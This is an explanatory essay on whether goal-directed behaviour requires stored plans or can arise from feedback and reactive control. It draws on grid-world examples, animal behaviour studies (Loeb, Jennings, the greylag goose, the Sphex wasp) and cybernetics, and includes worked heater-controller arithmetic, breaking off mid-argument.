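# Whether goal-directed behaviour requires stored plans or can be explained by control mechanisms without them

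## What the question asks about goals, plans and mechanisms

Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about or maintain some condition across varied circumstances. A rat that finds the food in a maze from several starting points behaves this way, and so does a commuter who still gets home after a flood has closed the usual road. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees through a cold night arguably does too. People who study such cases disagree about what has to happen inside the agent to produce this behaviour. On one account, the agent works out a plan from its goal and its present situation, stores the plan and then carries it out. On rival accounts, the agent needs no plan and may instead run a loop that measures an error and reduces it, react to whatever is in front of it, or look up its response in a table.

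The disagreement spans psychology, the philosophy of action, control engineering and artificial intelligence, and the same words mean different things in each field. A fair part of it is about what those words mean, so they need to be defined before any argument can settle much.

A goal is the condition that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain. This definition does not require the agent to represent that condition, in a pattern of brain activity or a line of code, because whether it must do so is part of the dispute.

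### A goal on a small grid

Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells, and write each cell as (column, row), with row 1 at the top. The agent starts at (1,3), in the middle of the left edge, and moves one cell at a time: up, down, left or right. Its goal is to stand at (5,3), in the middle of the right edge. Walls block five cells, (3,2), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) and (3,4), which together form a pocket that opens towards the start. On this map S marks the start, G the goal and # a blocked cell:

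```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  #  .
S  .  .  #  G
.  .  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

Column 4 is open only in rows 1 and 5. Any route must therefore cross four columns and also move two rows away from row 3 and back, which takes at least eight moves. One eight-move route is right, up, up, right, right, right, down, down, and its mirror image along the bottom is just as short. Along either route, the distance to the goal, counted in columns plus rows, is 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the agent has to move further away for a while. A device that always reduces its distance cannot do that. It goes right twice and reaches (3,3), with the goal two columns away and walls on three sides. The only open neighbour, (2,3), is further from the goal, so the device gets stuck.

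*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines goals of this kind formally. A simple goal is a set of target conditions plus a time limit, which may be "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". The goal on the grid is "eventually be at (5,3)". Simple goals combine into sequences, which the agent must achieve in order, and into alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot in the paper must either take a machine through a series of repair steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The definition covers states of the world and the agent's actions, but not the agent's internal workings. It fits a thermostat a little awkwardly, because holding a temperature becomes a long chain of "next step" goals, but Richens and colleagues do not offer it as a complete account of goal-directed behaviour.

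Even under this plain definition, a single episode of behaviour can fit several goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat now or secure the cheese for later. The same run is consistent with all of these goals. Likewise, an agent that takes the eight-move route behaves exactly like one whose goal is to reach (5,3) within eight moves. To tell the goals apart, an observer has to change the circumstances and watch again, which is why the definition includes varied circumstances.

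### Policies, plans and loops

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might be in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses the most general version, in which the situation is the whole finite history so far and the rule returns either the next action or probabilities over actions. When the present state holds everything relevant, as it does on the grid, the rule can use the state instead of the history. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as an input, so it can give different actions for different goals. Anything that acts has a policy in this sense, including a thermostat, because a policy describes only what an agent would do, not how it arrives at doing it.

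A plan is an internal state that specifies several future actions or subgoals. The agent forms it from a goal and information about the current state, and it helps cause the actions that follow. This definition excludes an urge to turn left right now, which specifies only one immediate action, and a route that someone writes in a diary and never consults, which has no effect on what they do.

Roboticists often use the word "plan" more loosely. In *A plan*, a page of his textbook on planning, LaValle (2020) says that a plan may be a sequence of actions or may give actions as a function of the state, so that the right action is available whatever happens. The starting point hardly matters for a plan of the second kind, as LaValle notes in *8.1 Motivation* (2020), because it specifies an action for every state. By the definition above, such a plan is a policy, because it was not formed from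 the agent's current state, even though a planning program may have computed it. Some of the apparent conflict between engineers who say that robots need plans and theorists who say that agents do without them comes from this difference in usage.

"Open loop" and "closed loop" are terms from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, calls two systems closed loop if each influences the other in a cycle, and open loop if something breaks the cycle. For an agent and its surroundings, this means that a closed-loop agent observes the effects of its earlier actions, while an open-loop agent acts without observing them. Someone who crosses a dark room by counting steps is walking open loop, but with the light on they walk closed loop because they can see where each step has taken them.

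"World model" is the least settled of these terms. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that it now covers learned simulators, video generators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an estimate of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, with an error no larger than some stated bound. The narrower definition is more useful here because it specifies the information that planning requires. Planning means generating possible courses of action, predicting their outcomes and choosing among them by reference to a goal. On the grid, a list of the blocked cells and the rule for moving would be enough to predict outcomes. A world model is not itself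 a plan, because it does not specify which actions to take.

### The rival accounts as formulas

We treat time as a series of steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where s(t) is the state at time t and a(t) is the action.

A clockwork device runs through a fixed sequence once something sets it going:

a(t) = c(t)

Only the time appears on the right. A wind-up toy whose cam produces the eight moves above will reach (5,3) every time it starts from (1,3). If it starts one cell lower, at (1,4), its fourth move runs into the wall at (3,2).

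A reactive controller takes its action from the present state and compares no alternative futures:

a(t) = r(s(t))

The device that sticks at (3,3) is a reactive controller. It is also a feedback controller, because it measures the difference between a variable and its target and acts to reduce that difference. Other reactive controllers would not stick. For example, a table with a well-chosen action for every open cell fits the same formula and reaches the goal. Some feedback controllers fit the formula only if s(t) includes their memory. The common PID controller, which FBSwiki describes, responds to the sum of past errors as well as the present error, so s(t) has to include that sum.

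The stored-plan model has two stages:

p = F(g, s(0)), then a(t) = p(t)

Here F is the planning process, g the goal, and p(t) the entry in the plan for time t. Execution looks like clockwork because a(t) again depends only on the time, so the plan runs open loop. The difference is that F computes the sequence from the start and the goal. If the planner starts at (1,4), F returns another plan (down, right, right, right, right, up, up), which reaches the goal in seven moves. Changing g also changes the plan. LaValle (2020), in *10.1.3 A Plan and Its Execution*, says that such a sequence is enough where the effect of every action is completely predictable. If a wheel slips even once, the remaining moves may not lead to the goal.

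Few defenders of plans would accept that as a portrait of a sensible person, who looks up now and then and thinks again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give a formal model of an agent that does so. Its core is a pair of probability distributions:

p<sub>t</sub> ~ P(p<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, p<sub>t−1</sub>, g)

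a<sub>t</sub> ~ P(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, p<sub>t</sub>)

p<sub>t</sub> now stands for the whole plan the agent holds at time t. In the upper line, this plan depends on the current state, the previous plan and the goal. In the lower line, the action depends on the current state and the plan. The goal does not appear in the lower line, so it can affect the action only through the plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues spell out the upper line as a procedure. At each step the agent checks whether its old plan has run out or whether it is in a state the plan did not anticipate. If neither is true, it keeps the old plan and does no further computation. Otherwise it draws a random search budget, which caps how many states it may explore, and searches from its current state. The search favours states with a low estimated total distance, meaning the distance to reach the state plus a rough guess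 at the distance remaining, but includes some randomness. When the search reaches its budget, the agent takes the partial plan leading to the last state it selected and appends it to the old plan. On the grid, with straight column-and-row distance as the guess, a search that stops after three cells will probably return "right, right", and the agent will walk into the pocket and have to plan again there.

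The term p<sub>t−1</sub> makes this an account of plans, and more than a complicated policy over states, because the stored plan contains information that neither the state nor the goal supplies. Two such agents can be in the same cell with the same goal and act differently. At (2,3), one goes up because it holds the plan along the top, and the other goes down because it holds the plan along the bottom.

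Replanning at every step removes that difference. Model predictive control, a standard engineering method, does this. As Zhu describes it, the controller solves for a short run of future actions, carries out only the first, and then solves the problem again from the new state. If the solver keeps nothing from one step to the next, then for a fixed goal its action depends on s(t) alone, and the formula for a reactive controller fits it. Yet it compares alternative futures at each step, which a reactive controller does not do. The formula only covers what an action depends on, so two devices can share it and still differ completely in how they get from input to output.

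### Mechanisms with plans and mechanisms without them

A plan has no effect on behaviour unless some mechanism stores it and carries it out. In a robot, this might involve a list in memory, a counter that steps through the list, and motors that respond to each entry. If a rat has a plan, some lasting pattern in its brain must do the same job. People sometimes treat the question as a choice between plans and mechanisms, but finding a mechanism inside an agent is not evidence against a plan, because the question is whether that mechanism contains one.

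LaValle's *Execution* (2020) distinguishes two ways a planner, human or machine, can have a plan carried out. The planner can encode the plan and feed it to a programmable machine, or it can design a special-purpose machine, in which case, in LaValle's terms, the plan is the machine.

The second arrangement can make it hard to say whether the toy has a plan. Suppose a toymaker studies the grid, works out the eight moves from the goal and the starting state, and cuts a cam that causes them. On the stored-plan model the toy has no plan, because the model requires the agent itself to compute p from g and s(0). The toy computes nothing, since the toymaker did the planning. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, observes more generally that an actor suited to its usual setting can behave in ways that look deliberate without any machinery for deliberation, because the process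 that produced it slowly found those behaviours and built them in as reflexes. Natural selection can be such a process, and so can a long course of training. Anyone who infers a plan from clever behaviour therefore has to say what produced the cleverness and when.

### Three meanings of "requires"

The question "Does goal-directed behaviour require plans?" can mean whether plans are needed to produce the behaviour, whether they are needed to explain it, or whether behaviour must involve plans to count as goal-directed, and the answer can differ for each.

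Production concerns which mechanisms can work. If someone builds a device that has no plan and reaches (5,3) from every open cell, then that behaviour does not require a plan. A particular rat or person might still use one, since an agent may plan even where a less demanding mechanism would work. A large enough table of responses can reproduce any finite stretch of behaviour, so a claim that plans are necessary is substantive only when combined with limits on memory, on time, or on how much the agent could have known beforehand.

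Explanation concerns what an observer must cite to make sense of an action. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill reports a standard philosophical view that associations explain mere responses, while purposive actions must be explained by the agent's reasons. He argues that philosophers have wrongly treated two models of such explanation as competing accounts of one thing, and that neither fits every case. If he is right, citing plans could correctly explain some purposive acts but not others.

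A pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provides a little evidence about how people interpret behaviour. Eight people watched an agent move through a maze of doors, keys and gems on ten routes, six of which included detours or failures, and judged at intervals which gem it was after. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the answers of a program built on the assumption that the agent replans, and at 0.51 with those of a program built on the assumption that it follows a ready-made policy with random errors. The sample was very small. Because the study measured how observers interpret behaviour, its result would stand even if the creatures we usually watch hold no plans.

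The remaining question, whether behaviour without a plan counts as goal-directed, depends heavily on which definition is used. According to the essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, psychologists reserve the term for behaviour controlled by the agent's knowledge of what its goals are worth and how its actions lead to consequences. Behaviour that a stimulus triggers more or less automatically is habit. Richard Kennaway, in a comment on Sourbut's essay, requires only that the entity observe something and vary its actions as necessary to steer the observation to certain values. A thermostat meets Kennaway's definition but not the psychologists', and no experiment on thermostats could decide between the two definitions.

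Rajcic and Søgaard go further, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score for it shows only how well some formal model fits the system. Probing the system's internals does not solve this, they argue, because someone must first label the probe's training examples as goal-directed or not. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes intervening on systems to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information. Rajcic and Søgaard seem right about the label "goal-directed", at least while definitions differ this much. Their argument applies less to the narrower question of whether a particular agent has an internal state that lists future actions and drives them, because an experimenter can try to alter that state and see whether the actions change.

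Whether the wind-up toy counts as goal-directed depends on the definition. It fails the psychologists' test and Kennaway's, since it never varies its actions. But one definition that Rajcic and Søgaard examine, from MacDermott and colleagues, counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this goal" predicts its behaviour well. For someone who has only seen the toy start from (1,3), that hypothesis correctly predicts a shortest route every time.

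## Clockwork behaviour and the tests for a goal

René Descartes thought that animals were machines, and he took their skill as evidence. In a passage reprinted in *René Descartes (1596-1650) on Animal Minds* (2004), he grants that animals do many things better than people, just as a clock tells the time better than human judgement does, and he compares the swallows that come in spring to clocks. He also notes that dogs and cats scratch the ground as if to bury their excrement but hardly ever bury it, and he concludes that they act by instinct, without thinking. Three centuries later, naturalists were still looking for cases in which an animal continues an action that no longer serves its usual end, and they took these as a sign of blind mechanism.

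In a letter to Marin Mersenne of 30 July 1640, included in his *Correspondence*, Descartes adds an argument from automata. Suppose there were automata that perfectly imitated every human action a machine could imitate, and that we never took them for anything more than automata. He says we would then have no doubt that animals without reason are automata too, because they differ from us in the same ways as the automata do. Some of the automata he had in mind respond to an input, unlike clockwork. His *Treatise on Man* describes garden statues that move when a visitor steps on a hidden plate. Neither argument counts against plans in animals, because a machine can hold a plan.

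### Forced movements and trial and error

Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist who worked in the United States, tried to explain what kind of machine an animal is. He set out his theory of tropisms, or movements that a stimulus forces on the body, most fully in *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (1918). Loeb used it to explain how an insect flies or crawls towards a lamp. When the lamp is off to one side, the insect's two eyes receive unequal light. This sets off unequal chemical reactions on the two sides of the body, so the left and right muscles pull with different strength and the insect turns. Once it faces the lamp, the eyes receive equal light, the muscles pull equally, and the insect goes straight ahead, reaching the lamp without any representation of it.

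Loeb's best-known case was the caterpillar of the brown-tail moth. In spring these caterpillars leave their nest and climb to the tips of the branches, where the first leaves open, and they appear to be looking for food. Loeb put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window and leaves at the other. They gathered at the window end and starved. Separating the light from the leaves showed that the caterpillars moved towards light, which on a tree usually led them to leaves.

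The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings objected that even single-celled animals did not behave as Loeb's theory predicted. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he described how *Paramecium*, a swimming cell covered in fine hairs, responds to an obstacle or an irritating chemical. It backs away, turns towards one side and swims forward again, repeating this until the way is clear. The structure of its body, not the position of the stimulus, determines which side it turns towards, so the stimulus does not steer it as Loeb's lamp steers an insect.

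Jennings found a harder case in *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to a surface. He let grains of red dye drift onto its mouth. At first it did nothing, and then it bent to one side. When the grains kept coming, it reversed the beat of its hairs to drive the water away, then contracted into its tube. After several contractions it let go and swam off. The response changed while the stimulus stayed the same, so something in the cell must have kept a trace of what had already happened, which a controller that responds only to the present stimulus cannot do.

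However, Jennings had not found a plan, because an animal that tries a set of responses in turn until the irritation stops does not need to predict their effects. On the grid, a device that backed out of the pocket and then moved at random for a while would also eventually reach (5,3).

### The greylag goose

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), found a single action that combines a fixed movement with a taxis, a movement that a stimulus steers. They reported it in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). When a nesting goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the far side of the egg and pulls it back towards her. An egg rolls unevenly and tends to slip to one side, so she also moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course.

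When the experimenters took the egg away after the pull had begun, the goose went on drawing her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stopped. Those movements were corrections guided by the touch of the egg against her bill. The pull itself seemed to need the egg only to start. Lorenz held that animals inherit such movements as a set order of muscle actions. According to *How Animals Communicate*, he tried several names for them, including "hereditary coordination", before a conference of ethologists settled on "fixed action pattern". Tinbergen later used the looser "typical form".

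*Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration that draws on the psychologist Richard Marken's work, gives a reason to doubt that a movement that continues after its object has gone must come from a stored sequence. A person uses a mouse to hold a cursor on a target until the program disconnects the mouse from the cursor. For some time afterwards, the person continues making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target. So does a simulated feedback controller, which contains no stored movements. On this account, the goose controls the pressure of the egg against the back of her bill, and when the pressure vanishes she keeps pulling because the error remains.

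The demonstration shows that continuing the movement is weak evidence for a stored sequence, though it does not show that geese work this way. Timing the pull could distinguish the two accounts. A controller that suddenly loses all the pressure it maintains has a larger error and would probably pull faster, at least briefly, while a fixed sequence would continue at its usual speed.

### The Sphex story

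Philosophers and cognitive scientists have drawn broad conclusions from the behaviour of a digger wasp, *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, and she repeats this each time the cricket is moved, forty times in one instance. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story this way in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and compared the behaviour to subroutines in a computer.

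*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote's sources before Wooldridge and its retellings after him. Daniel Dennett first quoted it in 1973, as an example of a mechanistic explanation that makes no appeal to intentions. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the anecdote to describe the worry about free will that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Many other authors then repeated it as a plain fact about wasps.

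The French naturalist Henri Fabre did the original experiment and published it in 1879. He reported repeating it forty times with one wasp, who never changed her behaviour, and neither did any other wasp he tried in her colony. But the wasps in a second colony, some distance away, did change. After two or three trials, the first one seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. In a third place, the wasps never changed their behaviour. Fabre decided, without saying why, that the wasps that didn't change were the rule and the others an exception. As Keijzer notes, this conclusion suited Fabre's belief that God had created each species with its instincts.

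Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which is among his references. The same paragraph of that book includes a contrary result, which he left out. George and Elizabeth Peckham had repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex* and a grasshopper. On the first day the wasp went down alone four times, and the fifth time she dragged the prey in without pausing. The next day she again stopped inspecting after four removals, and on the last day she stopped after seven.

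Later results vary a good deal by species and by individual. G. P. Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from *Ammophila adriaansei*, a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, before the wasps broke out of the loop. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959 but got no more than three or four from another species, *Ammophila sabulosa*. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic version, published in 1985, with 31 wasps, putting the prey in fifteen places around each burrow in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in from one of those places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

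The visit may also have a purpose. Teschner saw that some wasps use it to turn round. They enter head first and must face outwards to grasp the prey, so a wasp that skips the visit has to learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey was also an adaptation, because badly placed prey can jam in the entrance when the wasp pulls it in.

Keijzer is right that the record does not support the popular story, but it does not show that wasps are flexible in general either. Lechner (2022) retells an episode more extreme than Fabre's. Frisch and Reinhard plugged three burrows in a greenhouse wall and returned several days later to find 252 katydids, a kind of bush-cricket, in a heap on the floor. Three wasps had kept hunting, catching an average of 84 katydids each, and had dropped every one at a plugged entrance. Catching that many katydids still takes a good deal of adjustment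 to circumstances, so a wasp can vary how it carries out each step while keeping the steps in a fixed order.

Even *Sphex*, the wasp in the popular story, is not a clockwork device, because she sees that the cricket has moved and fetches it back. A clockwork wasp would come out of the burrow and go through the motions of dragging in the missing cricket, as the goose does with her egg. Two rules would produce *Sphex*'s loop: "if you have just brought a cricket to the threshold, go in and look" and "if you come out and find it there, drag it in". By moving the cricket while she is inside, the experimenter prevents the second condition and keeps restoring the first. A wasp following these rules is a reactive controller, provided that the state includes what she has just done.

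The wasps that broke out of the loop need a further explanation. The Peckhams' wasp met the same situation five times and did something different on the fifth, so something inside her had changed, as it had in *Stentor*. Either learning or the fading of a response through repetition would explain the change. An endless loop would not have ruled out a plan either, because a wasp with a plan to put the cricket down, inspect the burrow and pull the cricket in would also loop if she went back to the first step whenever the cricket moved.

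Keijzer suggests that the story lasts partly because people automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and the wasp seems to change from an agent to a non-agent once an experimenter controls her completely. In *The Foundations of Cognition*, Müller warns of the opposite mistake, seeing anger in a thunderstorm or sabotage in a crashing computer. Since intuition can fail in both directions, several philosophers and biologists looked for tests that do not depend on it.

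### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Persistence means that a goal-directed system pushed off course changes what it does so that it still reaches or keeps its end. Plasticity means reaching the same end from different starting points and by different routes. William James described the idea in 1890 as "the fixed end, the varying means", in a passage that *Without Miracles* quotes. Air bubbles that rise under an upturned jar of water press against its roof for ever, but a frog under the same jar explores until it finds its way down and round the brim.

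The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined plasticity more exactly in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He used the term "variancy" for the collection of all sets of surrounding conditions under which a system, starting from a given state, would reach a given end. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and it is more plastic the larger the variancy. The behaviour produced by the table of responses for the grid is very plastic by this measure, although the table contains no plan.

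Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked instead at how a response matches its circumstances. Let e be the egg's drift to one side at a given moment and r the sideways correction of the goose's bill at the same moment. The egg stays on course only if

r = −e

An earlier wobble of the egg causes both its drift and, through the goose's sense of touch, the corrective movement of her bill. Over a range of possible wobbles, each correction cancels the drift that occurs with it, while a correction suited to a different drift would lose the egg. Sommerhoff called this relation directive correlation and thought it was what biologists meant by purpose.

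Persistence and plasticity are not enough to show that something has a goal, because a marble in a bowl has both. It rolls back when pushed away from the bottom, and it settles there by a different path from each point on the side where it is released. Yet hardly anyone would say that it has the goal of being at the bottom. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case, in which a mouse near a black hole ends up inside it whichever way it runs, so random movement and perfect pursuit look the same.

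Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, added a requirement to exclude the marble. The variables that bring about the end have to be independent, in the sense that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. If a round bowl's wall holds a marble of mass m at an angle θ from the bottom, gravity pulls it back along the wall with a force

F = mg sin θ

where g is the strength of gravity. Once θ is given, no other value of F is possible, so the two are not independent. In a heated room the heat escaping through an open window and the output of the heater can take any combination of values as far as physics is concerned. They match because a thermostat links them, and if someone cuts the wire, the heat still escapes but the heater no longer makes up for it. The marble has no such link to cut.

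A weakness of this requirement is that, with the wiring in place, the temperature determines the heater's output as fully as the angle determines the force on the marble. Nagel therefore has to judge independence with the link set aside, which means deciding which parts of the system count as the link. That decision takes some knowledge of how the system is built, so his test, unlike persistence and plasticity, is not purely behavioural.

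A pendulum clock fails much sooner, because if someone moves its hands back ten minutes, it stays ten minutes slow. It shows the right time only if it starts from the right setting. After a light push on the pendulum, however, the swing returns to its normal width. So even a clock shows persistence in the width of its swing, but not in the time it displays, which is what its owner cares about.

The results for the goose depend on which part of the action one examines. She persists in keeping the egg on course, because her bill follows it from side to side. Within a single pull she does not persist in getting it home, since she completes the movement even if the egg slips away. But if she then sees the egg still lying outside the nest, she reaches out and starts again, so she does persist over several pulls. As for plasticity, she retrieves eggs from different places but nearly always by the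 same means. The drift of the egg and the movement of her bill are independent in Nagel's sense, because only her nervous system makes them match.

On this evidence, the goose has a goal by the definition used here, and part of her method is fixed. The thermostat also passes all three tests, and the founders of cybernetics defined purpose in 1943 using the same kind of feedback. None of the tests shows whether the goose holds a plan, or whether she would stop rolling eggs that had lost their value for her, which is the sort of evidence psychologists ask for.

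### Mayr's programs

Many biologists avoided saying that a turtle comes ashore in order to lay its eggs, because it sounded as if a future event caused the present one. Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomic" in 1958 so that they could describe a process as directed towards an end without implying this. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr adopted the word, and in a 1974 essay he claimed that a teleonomic process owes its direction to a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it to an end. He argued that a wood thrush migrates in autumn "in order to escape" the cold, and that saying only that it migrates and "thereby escapes" leaves out the program that governs the journey.

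Mayr used the term "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end state only because of physical laws, such as a stone falling or hot iron cooling. These processes involve no program, and the marble's behaviour is one of them. He deliberately included machines among programmed systems, however, and one of his examples was a clock built to strike the hour. The clock is therefore teleonomic by Mayr's definition, although it fails the test of persistence with respect to the time.

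Nagel objected in "Teleology Revisited" (1977) that running on a program is not what makes a process goal-directed. The knee-jerk reflex plausibly depends on inherited instructions as much as migration does, but few people would say it has a goal. One can pick out the programs that direct a process to a goal only by already knowing which processes are goal-directed, and that requires the behavioural tests. The objection seems sound against Mayr's definition, but his claim may still be true as a causal hypothesis, that organisms pass the tests because of programs that natural selection has shaped.

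Mayr's word "program" is too broad for the question of plans. It covers both a route that a person works out one morning and keeps in mind, and whatever the goose inherits for pulling in eggs, because both are prearranged information that leads to an end. They differ in when the information formed and what it formed from. The person formed the route that morning, from a goal and the situation at the time. Natural selection shaped the goose's movement over many generations, in response to eggs that her ancestors lost. She repeats that movement with each new egg, much as a wind-up toy repeats the movement its toymaker built into it.

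An observer looking for evidence of a plan therefore needs to find actions that depend on the particulars of the case. Teschner described a wasp working on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away from the burrow. The wasp failed six times to grab it in time. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it up above the entrance, braked it with her legs while she turned round, and pulled it in. Teschner took this as a new strategy, and it may have been, but Jennings's trial and error would also produce one success after six failures.

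Baerends's work on how wasps feed their young is better evidence, though philosophers have given it much less attention than the moving cricket. A female *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. She visits each nest without carrying a caterpillar, and how much food she brings afterwards depends on what she finds. Baerends and his future wife replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so that they could count and change the caterpillars inside. They showed that the wasp responded to the larva's growth and the remaining food. A single visit affected her provisioning for the rest of the day and even into the next.

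So the wasp stores something based on the present condition of a particular nest, and it helps to cause several later actions. That meets most of the definition of a plan. The experiment leaves open whether the stored state specifies those actions, something like "three more caterpillars for this nest", or only sets how strongly she responds to that nest when she next has prey to deliver.

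## Pursuing a goal by feedback alone

Like Baerends's wasps, a simple feedback controller can store something that affects its later actions. In a heater, this stored quantity is easy to calculate, so we can check exactly what it contains.

### A heater that settles too low

Suppose the target is 20 degrees. At each step the room loses d = 1 degree through its walls, and the heater adds u(t), which is half the error e(t):

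T(t+1) = T(t) + u(t) − d

u(t) = 0.5 × e(t), where e(t) = 20 − T(t)

This is negative feedback, because the heater's output works against the error. If the room starts at 20 degrees, the error is zero and the heater adds nothing, so the temperature falls to 19. The heater then adds half a degree while the room loses one, which leaves 18.5, and the next readings are 18.25 and 18.125. The temperature approaches 18, where an error of 2 produces the 1 degree of heating needed to replace the loss. It cannot settle at 20, because the heater would be off.

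Engineers call the multiplier the gain. A gain of k leaves a shortfall of d/k, so a larger gain brings the room closer to the target. Above a gain of 2, however, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. With a gain of 2.5, and a unit that can cool as well as heat, the successive errors are 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.6 and 3.4. If each reading arrives one step late, the swings start to grow once the gain passes 1 instead of 2.

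A better way to remove the shortfall is to let the controller accumulate its past errors in a stored number, z. This is the integral term of the PID controller:

u(t) = 0.5 × e(t) + z(t)

z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.1 × e(t)

The stored number z stops changing only when the error is zero, and the temperature stops changing only when heating equals the loss d, so both are steady only if z = d = 1. If the room starts at 18 degrees with z at 0, the temperature stays within a tenth of a degree of 20 from the ninth step onwards. If someone then opens a window and the loss rises to 1.5, z climbs to 1.5.

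z comes close to being a plan. The controller forms it from the goal and from readings of the room, and it helps cause every later action. If the thermometer jammed at 20, the heater would go on adding 1 degree per step indefinitely, much as if it were following an instruction. But a plan specifies several future actions or subgoals, and z is a single quantity that feeds into whatever action comes next. It cannot hold "more tonight, less tomorrow morning", and the controller arrived at it without considering any future action. It is closer to an estimate of the present heat loss, which the heater never measures directly.

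### Purpose as feedback

The idea that loops like this could explain purpose came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in classifying behaviour by what an outside observer can see. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the three call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a condition, but a clock does not. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if the remaining error controls it as it proceeds. On this account, the torpedo is driven by an error that exists now,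 so its purpose is not a future event causing a present one.

The paper also claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. This is hard to reconcile with its own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for signals from the eye to reach the muscles and change the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feedback" has two meanings here. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but no later signal adjusts it. The snake is a counterexample unless that first signal counts as feedback, in which case the claim is true but weak, since almost any response to a stimulus would satisfy it.

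Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that a person who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. Their evidence that a feedback loop controls these details came from a disorder. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth without control. Rosenblueth knew of such a condition, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but as it carries a glass to the mouth it swings more and more widely until the water spills. The heater with a gain of 2.5 behaves in the same way. The resemblance suggests that feedback guides the hand, though the person could also be following a plan for when to pick up the glass and where to put it down.

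Their classification also includes prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This is still not planning as defined in this report, because the cat could extrapolate the mouse's path without comparing actions it might take.

### Taylor's clock and Scheffler's cat

Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that these definitions are too loose. He noted that a motionless object counts as "behaving" if the things around it move. Nahas reports two more of his examples. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, because it would reach a final condition with a definite correlation in time to another event. A roulette wheel would also count as purposeful if someone added a weight to it.

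In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied partly by accepting the consequences. According to Nahas, they revised the classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. They also held that purpose comes in degrees, a view that Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), also finds in Braithwaite and Nagel. That makes it easier to accept the roulette wheel as purposeful, but it does little to justify including the clock, which would have stopped at midnight whatever happened around it. A definition that requires the result to recur across varied circumstances excludes the clock.

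Neither device measures an error, so these examples don't count against the claim about feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that the critics mostly attacked the word "teleological" and the decision to treat the system as a black box, while both sides took the concept of feedback for granted.

The black box is where the account is weakest. As Nahas quotes them, Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted purpose to be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of what is inside the acting object. Consider the heater again, without its integral term. It has a target of 20 and supplies half the error:

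0.5 × (20 − T) = 10 − 0.5T

Another heater has a target of 18, supplies half of its own error and adds 1 degree of background heat at every step:

1 + 0.5 × (18 − T) = 10 − 0.5T

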